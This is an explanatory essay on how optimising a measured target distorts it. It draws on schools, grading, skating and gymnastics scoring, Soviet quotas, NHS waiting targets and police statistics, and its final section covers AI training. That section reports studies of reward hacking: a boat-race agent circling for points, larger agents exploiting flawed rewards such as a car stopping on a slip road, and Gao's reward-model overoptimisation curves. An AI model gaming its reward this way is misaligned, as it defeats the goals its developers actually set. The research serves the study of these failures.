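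The average effect of such programmes is smaller. According to Education Week (2011), the National Academies' review found that gains from holding schools accountable shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations when researchers used outside tests. That is a move from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. This is disappointing for a large national policy, but it is still a gain, even after any losses that teaching to the test caused in the subjects those tests covered. The National Academy of Sciences review also found that state and NAEP scores mostly rose together from 2003 to 2007, with smaller rises on NAEP.

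Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001 while England continued, which allows a test of what happens when a measure is removed. In *A Natural Experiment in School Accountability* (2013), Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared pupils' GCSE results in the two countries, allowing for earlier attainment. Results in Wales fell behind England's by nearly two GCSE grades per pupil in total across all subjects, though the best quarter of schools were unaffected. Publishing the tables had drawn attention to the C/D boundary, but it had apparently also kept results up in weaker schools.

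However, the tables rewarded GCSE results, so some of the gap could exist because English schools kept coaching pupils and choosing easy qualifications, while Welsh schools no longer had the same reason to do so. The international PISA tests offer a partial check because they don't affect any English or Welsh school's ranking. Wales scored below England in 2006, when it first had separate results, and was further behind in 2009. This is consistent with a real decline, but there is no comparable Welsh figure from before 2001, and the two countries differed in other ways, including school spending.

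The school results fit the economists' view better than the claim that a rewarded metric must end up damaging its target. Scores usually exaggerate the improvement, sometimes by a factor of four, but pupils have often learned something. The outside tests mostly cover mathematics and reading, so they also miss any effect on art, history or curiosity.

### Too many A grades

Grades can lose information without anyone teaching to a test. At Harvard, A's made up a third of all marks in 2010 and over 60% by 2025, according to an internal report described in Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026). If 60% of marks are A's, two marks picked at random are both A's 36% of the time, compared with 11% when the share was a third. As the share of A's rose, employers and graduate schools choosing between applicants could rely less on grades to distinguish outstanding work from good work.

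Professors award the marks, and a professor who marks strictly when others don't suffers for it. Harvard FAS's *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* records the argument that informal appeals to tighten grades have small, temporary and uneven effects, and that junior staff, women and minorities know the disadvantages of strict marking best. Supporters presented a grade cap as a way for all professors to tighten their grading at once.

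In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap A grades. From autumn 2027, A's may go to at most 20% of the students in a class plus four more, so a class of 20 can have eight and a class of 80 can have 20 (GBH, *Harvard limits number of students who get A grades*, 2026). The faculty also voted 498 to 157 to base internal honours on students' average percentile rank instead of their grade-point average (Harvard Magazine, *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*). They rejected a proposal to let courses opt out, by 364 to 292, and the university will reassess the policy after three years (CBS News, *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded*).

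Harvard FAS expected the cap to bring the share of A's down to about 35%, if nothing else changed. Two marks picked at random would then both be A's about 12% of the time. But the "plus four" allows A's for 40% of a class of 20 and for everyone in a class of five, so students who want A's have a reason to prefer small classes. The rule also doesn't limit A-minuses, so marks could bunch there instead. It is too early to know whether either will happen.

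The cap also removes some information from grades. Educators call a mark *criterion-referenced* if it depends only on what a student can do, and *norm-referenced* if it depends on how the student compares with others. A cap makes an A partly norm-referenced, so the tenth-best student in a brilliant class of 20 can't get one, however good the work is. Critics quoted by GBH called the cap an arbitrary quota and a threat to professors' autonomy.

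An older experiment suggests how students may respond. In 2004 Wellesley College told departments with high grades to keep the average in most introductory and intermediate courses at B+ or below. Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana found that grades fell, but that students then moved away from the affected departments and rated their professors lower. Professors had been lenient to avoid these reactions.

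### Figure skating sets a price on every jump

Until the early 2000s, each figure skating judge gave two marks out of 6.0, one for technical merit and one for presentation. Only the order in which each judge's marks ranked the skaters counted, so a judge who thought one skater slightly better had as much influence as a judge who thought the same skater far better. A later skater's marks could also reverse the order of two who had already finished. Judges did not have to say which jump or spin accounted for a difference in their marks.

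Judges and national federations exploited this. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair by five judges to four, although the Russians had made a visible error. The French judge said her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians, but later withdrew the statement. The International Skating Union (ISU) gave the Canadians a second gold medal and replaced the judging system by 2004.

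Under the new rules, each jump, spin and step sequence has a published base value. Judges raise or lower that value according to how well the skater performs the element, and give separate marks for qualities of the whole programme, such as skating skills and interpretation. The ISU also hid which judge had given which mark, hoping to make vote-trading harder. The economist Eric Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a judge from one's own country grew slightly after the reforms. Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to catch a biased judge, and the ISU ended it in 2016.

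Under itemised scoring, skaters and coaches could see how many points each element was worth. Any jump in the second half of a programme earned a 10% bonus on its base value, because jumping on tired legs is harder. A triple Lutz worth 6.0 points early on was worth 6.6 later. For years skaters used the bonus for some of their jumps. At the 2018 Olympics the Russian skater Alina Zagitova, aged 15, put every jump of both her programmes in the second half. She and her teammate Evgenia Medvedeva tied in the free skate, the longer of the two programmes, and Zagitova won gold by 1.31 points overall.

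Suppose the seven jump elements in a free skate have a total base value of 46. Placing them all in the second half adds 4.6 points, while splitting that value evenly between the halves adds 2.3. The difference is larger than the margin that decided the gold medal. The bonus left out the balance of the programme, and critics complained that Zagitova spent the first half waiting to jump. The marks for composition were supposed to cover balance, but they didn't fall enough to cancel the gain from jumping late.

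Performing seven jumps late in a programme is harder, and the ISU had chosen to reward that, so it is hard to call this strategy cheating, or even a pure failure of the metric. But the ISU had set the reward for each jump separately, without considering what a programme would look like if a skater collected every reward.

The ISU responded in four months. From the 2018–19 season, the bonus applied only to the last jump element of the short programme and the last three of the free skate. If those three are worth 27 of the 46 points, a skater can gain at most 2.7. The rule remained in place through the 2025–26 Olympic season. The ISU acted quickly partly because anyone watching television could see the layout, whereas it took a second test to expose Kentucky's scores.

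Judges had been able to raise a jump's grade for a "varied position in the air", so skaters began to hold an arm overhead in jump after jump, whether or not it suited the music. The ISU removed that phrase from the criteria in the same revision. It also cut the base value of a quadruple Lutz from 13.6 to 11.5 and widened the range of quality grades from ±3 to ±5, so that a badly performed quadruple jump would earn less compared with a good, easier one.

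Quadruple jumps still earned a lot of points. At the 2022 Olympics Alexandra Trusova, who was 17, attempted five in the free skate, won that part of the competition and finished second overall. Because such jumps are easier for small, light bodies, the points table also rewarded coaches who pushed very young girls, and it didn't account for the girls' long-term health. In 2022 the ISU voted to raise the minimum age for senior events from 15 to 17 in stages by the 2024–25 season, rather than try to include health in the scoring. At the same congress it reduced the five marks for the whole programme to three, so that judges had less to assess at once.

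### Gymnastics removes the ceiling

Gymnastics had the same problem as Harvard, but earlier. Under the old "perfect 10" system, a routine that met every requirement and earned enough bonus points started from 10, and judges deducted for errors. Any further difficulty added nothing to the score. At the 2004 Olympics, judges mistakenly started one of South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young's routines at 9.9 instead of 10. Yang finished third in the all-around final, and the missing tenth of a point would have been enough for gold.

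In 2006 the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) introduced a difficulty score with no upper limit and added it to an execution score out of 10. The change let judges distinguish a hard routine from an extremely hard one, but it also gave gymnasts a reason to attempt skills they couldn't perform safely.

The clearest case was the Produnova, a vault with a handspring onto the table and a double front somersault off it. A gymnast who under-rotates may land on her neck. Yelena Produnova first performed it in 1999. In 2012 it had a difficulty score of 7.1, compared with 6.5 for the vault that most of the best gymnasts were doing. A gymnast who landed the Produnova on her feet but then fell, and got 7.4 for execution, would total 14.5. That is the same total as for a vault of difficulty 5.5 performed almost cleanly, with 9.0 for execution. A few gymnasts from countries without strong teams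 noticed that the Produnova could take them to finals they would otherwise have missed. Yamilet Peña of the Dominican Republic reached the 2012 Olympic vault final with it, about six years after the limit on difficulty ended.

The FIG lowered the vault's value to 7.0 for the next Olympic cycle and to 6.4 from 2017. It has also set cautious values for some new skills from the start. In 2019 it gave Simone Biles's new beam dismount, two somersaults with two twists, a lower value than she and many others thought its difficulty deserved, citing the risk to other gymnasts who might try it. In such cases the FIG deliberately makes the score a less accurate measure of difficulty, because an accurate score would encourage gymnasts to risk injury.

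Biles objected that this penalised a gymnast who could do the skill safely. A single published value has to apply to her and to everyone who might copy her, so it can't be right for both. The FIG normally rewrites its main rules once every four years, after the Olympics, so a vault can keep a wrong value for that long. The ISU can adjust its values every season.

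## Do targets do more harm than good? Evidence from quotas and public services

The Soviet Union ran nearly all of its industry by metrics for about 60 years. Planners gave each factory an output target, and the manager's bonus and career depended on meeting it. In planning and public services, a "target" is a required level of a metric, such as 1,000 tonnes of glass, not the purpose behind it. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed émigrés about how Soviet managers had coped with their targets in the 1930s and 1940s, and published the results in 1957. In 1958 the British economist Alec Nove described what he called the problem of success indicators.

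### Tonnes, square metres and roubles

According to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), there were about 12 million identifiable goods, but the annual plan balanced supply and demand for fewer than 30,000. Millions of others appeared in the plan only within groups such as men's footwear. A factory could therefore meet its target with casual shoes while people were short of work boots.

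A factory's choice of what to make within its group depended on the unit of measurement. A tonne of glass makes about 100 square metres of window 4 mm thick, or 200 square metres 2 mm thick. Thick glass therefore meets a target in tonnes with less cutting and handling, while thin glass meets a target in square metres with less raw material. Nove reported that Soviet sheet glass was too heavy when planners measured it in tonnes, and that sheet steel and paper were too thick for the same reason. When planners measured glass in square metres, it came out too thin.

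Quotas that counted items favoured small ones. One shoe factory reportedly made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes, because it could get more pairs from the same amount of leather.

Measuring output in roubles let planners add up different goods. But the usual measure, gross output, included the cost of materials, so managers gained by using expensive ones. Suppose a workshop does 5 roubles' worth of sewing on each coat. A coat made from 10 roubles of cloth counts as 15 roubles of output, and one made from 30 roubles of cloth counts as 35, though the work is the same.

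Pricing also distorted Soviet output figures. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* describes how planners measured output from 1928 to 1950 in the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". A machine designed in 1935 had no 1926 price, so somebody had to invent one, and a high price made output look larger. A declassified CIA analysis concluded that new products introduced hidden inflation into the official growth figures, especially for machinery. Indexes based on physical quantities of sample goods showed substantially slower growth and suggested that the economy seldom met its overall targets.

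The most famous Soviet example, a factory that met its target with a single gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, but people have since retold it as fact. There were also real cases. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured their output in tonnes. Transport organisations had targets in tonne-kilometres, so they gained by carrying heavy goods over long distances.

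Nove took his examples from Soviet publications. These examples and the émigrés' accounts show that factories did these things, but not how often. Editors had more reason to print a complaint about an absurd chandelier than a report about an ordinary one.

### Why managers hid what they could produce

Planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, a practice economists call the *ratchet*. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote Nove's remark that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

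The usual explanation is that a manager who produces more this year gets a harder target next year. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues re-examine this explanation with a model in which the manager gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and an extra reward for exceeding it. A numerical example suggests the explanation is incomplete.

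Suppose the bonus is 100 roubles for reaching the target plus 2 for each unit above it, and next year's target equals this year's output. The current target is 100 and the factory can make 125. A manager who makes 125 straight away earns 150 in the first year and 100 in each of the next four, for a total of 550. A manager who raises output by 5 units a year earns 110 every year, which is also 550 over the five years.

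So hiding capacity earns nothing extra if all goes well. But if late deliveries cut capacity to 117 in the third year, the cautious manager still meets that year's target of 110 and earns the bonus, while the other manager misses a target of 125 and loses the whole bonus.

Soviet supplies were chronically short, so the managers Berliner studied hoarded materials, workers and spare capacity as a margin of safety. They also rushed to meet their quotas at the end of each period, which Russians called storming. Their supervisors often knowingly let this happen, because they were judged on the same figures.

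### Three responses to a target

A factory that reports 105% of its target may really have improved by working harder or wasting less. It may instead have moved effort away from things that nobody measured, such as quality or repairs. Or its manager may have reported output that didn't exist. Kelman and Friedman (2007), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, use *effort substitution* for the shift in effort and reserve *gaming* for making measured performance look better than it is. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" for both, so researchers can disagree about how much gaming there was while agreeing about what people did.

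Each response to a target leaves different evidence. A separate measure of the same thing should show any real improvement, the work that the target ignores should show whether effort was moved away from it, and an audit should reveal falsified records. Some practices are hard to classify, though. For example, English hospitals had to get emergency patients into a bed within 12 hours, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

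Whether a target does harm also depends on what it is compared with. A government deciding whether to keep a target needs to know how the same service would do without it, which is much harder to observe than how the service did before the target. But a before-and-after comparison may credit the target with improvements caused by extra money or new treatments, and a comparison with an ideal service counts any misdirected effort as harm. Bevan and Hood point out that the Soviet Union industrialised a backward economy under its quotas, but nobody can observe how it would have done with the same ambitions and no quotas.

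### Hospitals under "targets and terror"

The hospital targets that the British government set for England from 2000 are much easier to assess. The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) is free to patients, and long waits had been a problem for 40 years. From 2001 the government gave each NHS organisation a star rating, a single score based on about 50 measures. A few key targets, including waiting times, mattered most. The government published the ratings, and managers of organisations with bad ratings risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this "targets and terror" and compare it to a milder version of the Soviet system.

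The reported results were impressive. The share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but by 2003 even the worst managed nearly 70%. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

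Some of the figures were false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses normally declines fairly smoothly as the minutes pass, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Auditors also found that nine NHS organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments were mistakes by junior staff, and others looked deliberate.

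Hospitals also met targets by delaying or cancelling other patients' care. Some kept people waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. Doctors reported that hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waits. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

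Patients' reports offer a rough check on the emergency figures. In surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The official share rose from about 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05. If the figures are comparable, the increase patients reported was a little over 40% of the official increase. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the comparison suggests that the improvement was real but exaggerated, as with many of the school test scores.

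Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the progress was real, because nobody had audited the data systematically. Their evidence comes from separate inquiries, which found that between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. This shows that some hospitals harmed patients to meet targets, but not that patients as a whole were worse off. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, written for a debate in the *British Medical Journal*, Bevan (2009) himself answered no, arguing that targets had brought real improvements in care.

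### England compared with Scotland

Scotland shows what might have happened to English hospital waits without the new targets. The two countries had the same health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. English hospitals then had to cut their maximum wait for planned admission from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months by the end of 2005. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee, but it didn't publish each hospital's waits or punish managers for long ones.

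Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, measured how waits changed in England and Scotland between the two years before devolution and the four years from April 2000, then subtracted Scotland's change from England's. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that affected waits equally in both countries.

| Patients' position in the range of waits | Change in England relative to Scotland, in days |
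| --- | --- |
| 10th percentile (short waits) | +0.9 |
| 25th percentile | +1.1 |
| 75th percentile | −11 |
| 90th percentile (long waits) | −55 |
| Average | −13 |

The targets seem to have mainly reduced long waits, as intended. The slight increase in short waits could mean that hospitals sometimes treated people who had waited longest ahead of people with more urgent needs. But the share of urgent patients English hospitals admitted within two weeks had begun to diverge from Scotland's before the targets, so Propper and colleagues couldn't attribute the divergence to the targets.

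Much of the 55-day gap comes from rising waits in Scotland. The regression figures imply that the 90th-percentile wait fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 days in Scotland. Comparing England only with its own past would therefore make the targets' effect look smaller. The 55-day figure is right if English waits would otherwise have risen as Scottish ones did. Propper and colleagues think this plausible, since waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed similar trends.

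*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) also found that the share of patients waiting over 6, 9 and 12 months fell in England relative to Scotland. The results differed between published and unpublished data, but both favoured England.

Propper and colleagues checked whether hospitals had moved effort away from work that the waiting targets didn't cover. Planned admissions in England rose by 11% relative to Scotland, with no significant change in emergency admissions or in how long patients stayed. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7%. But within England, death rates were no different in hospitals under more pressure from the targets, so the fall in deaths may have had another cause.

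They measured this pressure by the share of waiting patients who would miss the target if the hospital didn't treat them within the next three months. When the share was one percentage point higher, hospitals admitted nearly 1% more patients. They also suspended about 2% more patients from the list and removed nearly 3% more, and neither group counted towards the target. Hospitals therefore both admitted more patients and manipulated their lists.

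Some removals may have been sensible, because people on old lists had recovered or gone elsewhere. Propper and colleagues found no sign that the removals harmed patients, but admit that their measures cover only people whom hospitals treated, which leaves out anyone who dropped off a list and never got an operation.

### The four-hour target and deaths

Under a separate target, emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival from 2004, which the government relaxed to 95% in 2010. Kelman and Friedman looked for side effects in all 155 English hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They found dramatic improvements in waits and no evidence of the harmful effects that people had predicted. But every hospital had the same target, so they couldn't compare them with English hospitals that had none.

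Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used another method to estimate what would have happened without the target, based on records of 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013. A graph of how long patients stayed has a large spike just before four hours, which wouldn't be there if doctors ignored the clock. They fitted a smooth curve to the stays of under 180 minutes and over 400 minutes, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between without the target. On this estimate, the target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by an average of 59 minutes for those who left within four hours only because of the target.

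Estimating the effect on deaths was harder, because the target changed which patients left just before four hours. Patients who need longer in the department tend to be sicker, so adding them to those who leave just before four hours raises that group's death rate even if the target doesn't affect anyone's health.

An example with numbers chosen to match the estimates shows how the method deals with this. Suppose that without a target, 2,000 patients would leave during the fourth hour and 50 of them would die within 30 days. The target adds 1,000 patients who would have left later, 37 of whom would have died. If the target had no effect on health, 87 of the combined group would die, or 2.9%. If only 75 die, or 2.5%, the target has prevented 12 deaths. Comparing this 2.5% with the original 50 in 2,000, also 2.5%, would lead to the wrong conclusion that the target made no difference.

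Gruber and colleagues estimated that deaths within 30 days fell by about 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among patients affected by the target. After a year the reduction was about 3%. They put the cost at about $43,000 per year of life saved.

The target also distorted decisions. Doctors ordered more tests, and the chance of admission to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions involved no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital, so many of them were probably made only to end the measured wait. Kelman and Friedman had found no such side effects in the earlier period.

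Two comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives. For the most serious conditions, the target shortened stays by more than usual but caused no more extra admissions than usual, and deaths fell by more. When wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions but shortened stays about as much as usual, and deaths fell by about the same amount.

The method assumes that doctors didn't select healthier patients to move ahead of the deadline. Patients' ages and ambulance arrivals fit this assumption. The patients who moved had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the estimate too low. The method also assumes that the target had no effect on people who left within three hours. If doctors neglected some of those patients to deal with others near the deadline, the estimate would miss the harm, but several checks found no sign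 of this.

Falsified times can't explain much of the result either. Gruber and colleagues estimate that hospitals miscoded fewer than 1% of records, and false times wouldn't lower the number of deaths. But the study compares the same hospitals with and without the four-hour incentive, keeping their staff and computer systems the same, so it doesn't measure the effect of the whole policy since 2000.

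### Crime figures and rat tails

Police statistics provide stronger evidence of falsification than of improvement or harm. Under CompStat, a system introduced in New York in 1994, police chiefs regularly questioned local commanders about their crime figures. The criminologists John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers. More than 100 said pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. For example, a theft counted as a less serious offence if the stolen goods were worth $1,000 or less, so some officers searched the internet for lower prices for the goods.

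Retired officers may have grudges, and a survey of them can't show how many reports were altered or that the fall in crime was false. Murders, which are hard to hide or reclassify, fell from over 2,200 in 1990 to 536 in 2010. The criminologist Franklin Zimring checked police figures against health records for murders and insurance claims for car thefts, and found that the decline was mostly real. CompStat may have caused some of the decline, but crime also fell in many cities that didn't use it.

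A rat bounty in French colonial Hanoi, which the historian Michael Vann reconstructed from colonial archives, failed more clearly. In 1902 the authorities feared that rats from the city's new sewers would spread plague. Hired rat-catchers killed thousands a day, and over 20,000 on one day in June, but the rat population didn't obviously shrink. Officials then offered residents a payment for each tail, to avoid handling whole corpses. People began to see live rats without tails, because catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. The authorities ended the bounty when inspectors also found people farming rats.

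Vann's evidence establishes that people exploited the metric in a way that worked directly against its purpose. Nobody counted Hanoi's rats before and after the bounty, so the evidence doesn't show that the bounty increased their number.

Hanoi is a better example than the story about cobras in Delhi, which has much weaker support. The German economist Horst Siebert made the cobra story famous in a 2001 book, but nobody seems to have traced it to a record from the time. British officials did pay for dead snakes in parts of India, so it could have happened.

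### Why some targets helped

A shorter wait in an emergency department usually benefits the patient, whereas a rat's tail can earn money while the rat is still alive. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) opposed a plan to abolish the four-hour target because waits much longer than four hours noticeably increase deaths among admitted patients. A study of over five million patients in England, reported in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED*, found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. By Baker's measure of distortion, the angle between shorter waits and better health was probably well under 90 degrees.

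Hospitals also had little to gain by hiding their capacity. The government announced the cuts in maximum waits years in advance and set the same limits for every hospital, so, unlike a Soviet factory, a hospital that did unusually well one year didn't risk getting a harder target than its neighbours the next. The long notice also gave managers time to reorganise their services instead of looking for a quick fix. Propper and colleagues suggest two further reasons: most staff already agreed that long waits were a problem, and the NHS was getting more money. Their estimates for waiting times allow for spending, but extra money still makes a hospital easier to reorganise.

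*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) points out that ambulance services throughout the UK had the same eight-minute target, but it counted towards star ratings only in England, and only England met it. Part of that success was false, because some English services altered their recorded response times. Still, the target had little effect where managers faced no consequences for missing it.

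A limit that helps in one place may do harm in another. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* warns that results from the four-hour limit might not apply to other limits. A two-hour limit, for instance, could make doctors rush examinations that need more time. In *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, Davies accepts that the English targets worked but argues that badly designed ones could do more harm than good.

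Even a well-chosen target has little effect when hospitals have no realistic chance of meeting it. Since 2012 an English standard has required that 92% of people on a waiting list have waited less than 18 weeks. Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, found strong evidence that hospital organisations clustered at exactly 92% from 2015 to 2020, which suggests that they were managing their lists to reach the threshold. The cluster disappeared during the pandemic, when almost no organisation could reach 92%. By June 2024 the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven main waiting-time targets, according to Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024), which recommends having only a few targets and basing them on how much care the service can provide.

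## Does a stronger optimiser exploit the metric more? Evidence from AI training

AI researchers can make an optimiser stronger while keeping the metric the same, by enlarging a system, training it for longer or letting it choose from more candidates. A government cannot do the equivalent with hospital managers, making them ten times as capable while still judging them by waiting times. Sometimes the researchers can also measure the target separately. If strength alone leads to exploitation, the stronger systems should score higher on the metric and do worse on the target.

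### Where the reward comes from

Developers can train an AI system with a reward model, an automatic check such as software tests, or a hand-written formula that gives points for particular events. Hand-written formulas often include points for partial progress, because an untrained system that earns nothing until it completes the task may never complete it and so never learn. Adding these points is called reward shaping, and Google DeepMind (2020) warns that it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a boat race gives 100 points for finishing and 5 for each of ten markers on the way, so a boat that completes the course earns 150. If the markers reappear, a boat that circles and hits 100 of them earns 500 without finishing. One safe design gives points for progress and subtracts the same number for going backwards, so a loop earns nothing.

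### Boats, traffic and Go

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for getting round it. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players. The agent was weak by today's standards, so finding the exploit took many attempts but little intelligence.

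Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the strength of the optimiser. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and judged them by a true reward. To make the agents stronger, they mainly enlarged their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

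In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks avoided slowing them by stopping the car on the slip road.

Suppose there are 20 other cars and every trip is 10 km. If the car merges at 60 km/h and slows the others from 100 to 90, the average speed is 89 km/h and the average journey takes 6.8 minutes. If the car stays on the slip road and its journey takes an hour, the average speed rises to 95 km/h, but the average journey takes 8.6 minutes. Stopping one car has little effect on the average speed because its speed can't go below zero, but its journey time has no upper limit.

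The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it fell suddenly when the agents reached a certain strength and switched to a different strategy, so the trend among weaker agents did not predict the fall. The flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so the flawed reward would have looked good in a check of ordinary behaviour.

In the other four cases, larger networks did no such damage. One Riverraid reward paid the agent for staying alive and penalised shooting, although the true reward was the game's score, which depends partly on shooting enemies. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane safe by holding it still at the start of the level. Pan and colleagues designed all nine rewards to be flawed, so five in nine is not an estimate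 of how often real rewards fail.

When the metric and the target are the same, a strong optimiser has nothing to exploit. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems. One is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in the second game of the 2016 match in which it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was so unconventional that some players suspected a mistake by the operator, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo's makers wanted it to win and rewarded it for winning. Dharna and colleagues think the same kind of search produces both discoveries like this and exploits like the boat's circling. They also argue that large models trained on internet data can make the old failures worse. But they chose their cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens.

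### Gao's curves

Pan's agents were small networks in simulations. For a language model, the target is usually people's opinion of its answers, and collecting enough opinions to trace a curve would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against an imitation and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the answers.

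Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The average gold score, counted from its starting level, was close to

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n selection
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how much the answers improve early on, and β reflects how quickly the imitation's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

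With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates it is still 1.16, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Selection can therefore lower the gold score through overoptimisation, but only slowly as candidates are added. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

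Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they chose it using at most 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

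Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the starting model than best-of-n did, but its best gold score was higher. Penalising divergence raised the imitation's score without improving the gold score at any given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model was barely better than guessing.

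The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference to how much it exploited the metric at equal pressure. A model with 6 billion parameters performed better overall than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the imitation's score and the gold score was almost the same.

The comparison covers only two model sizes, and its result seems to conflict with Pan's. One possible explanation is that larger networks in the traffic simulation could learn strategies that smaller ones couldn't, while both of Gao's language models could already write the kinds of answers that the reward model overrated. The gold model also only stands in for human judgement, and it has the same basic design as its imitations, so people might object to answers that it scored highly.

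Other methods train a language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, although a simple quadratic curve fits about as well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, so in that respect the weaker optimisers exploited the metric more.

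### Why distance doesn't rank methods by risk

Gao's curves might suggest that a method is riskier the further it moves a system from its starting behaviour. If so, training would be the most dangerous method, since it can change almost anything, and rewriting a prompt would be the safest.

Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely answers. All three are worthless, but the metric gives the second one a point. One method raises the first answer's share to 70% and cuts the other two to 15% each, a divergence of 0.28 nats from the original distribution. Another method raises the second answer's share from 33% to 40% and cuts the third's to 27%, a divergence of 0.013 nats. The first method diverges about 20 times as much, yet it reduces the metric's average error from 0.33 to 0.15, while the second increases it to 0.40.

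Wahi also constructs an example with five possible answers and two metrics, both on the same scale as the true value:

| Answer | Share at the start | True value | Metric A | Metric B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Metric A overrates two rare answers, and metric B overrates the most common one. Before selection, the average true value is 0.31. Choosing the best of eight answers by metric A raises it to 0.68, because answer c now wins more than half the time. With thousands of candidates, the winner is nearly always answer e, and the value drops to 0.10. Selecting by metric B lowers the value from the start, towards zero as answer a wins more often.

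Best-of-eight selection with metric A shifts the answers by 1.1 nats and more than doubles their value. Unlimited selection with metric B eliminates their value, yet shifts them by only 0.69 nats because answer a already made up half of the answers.

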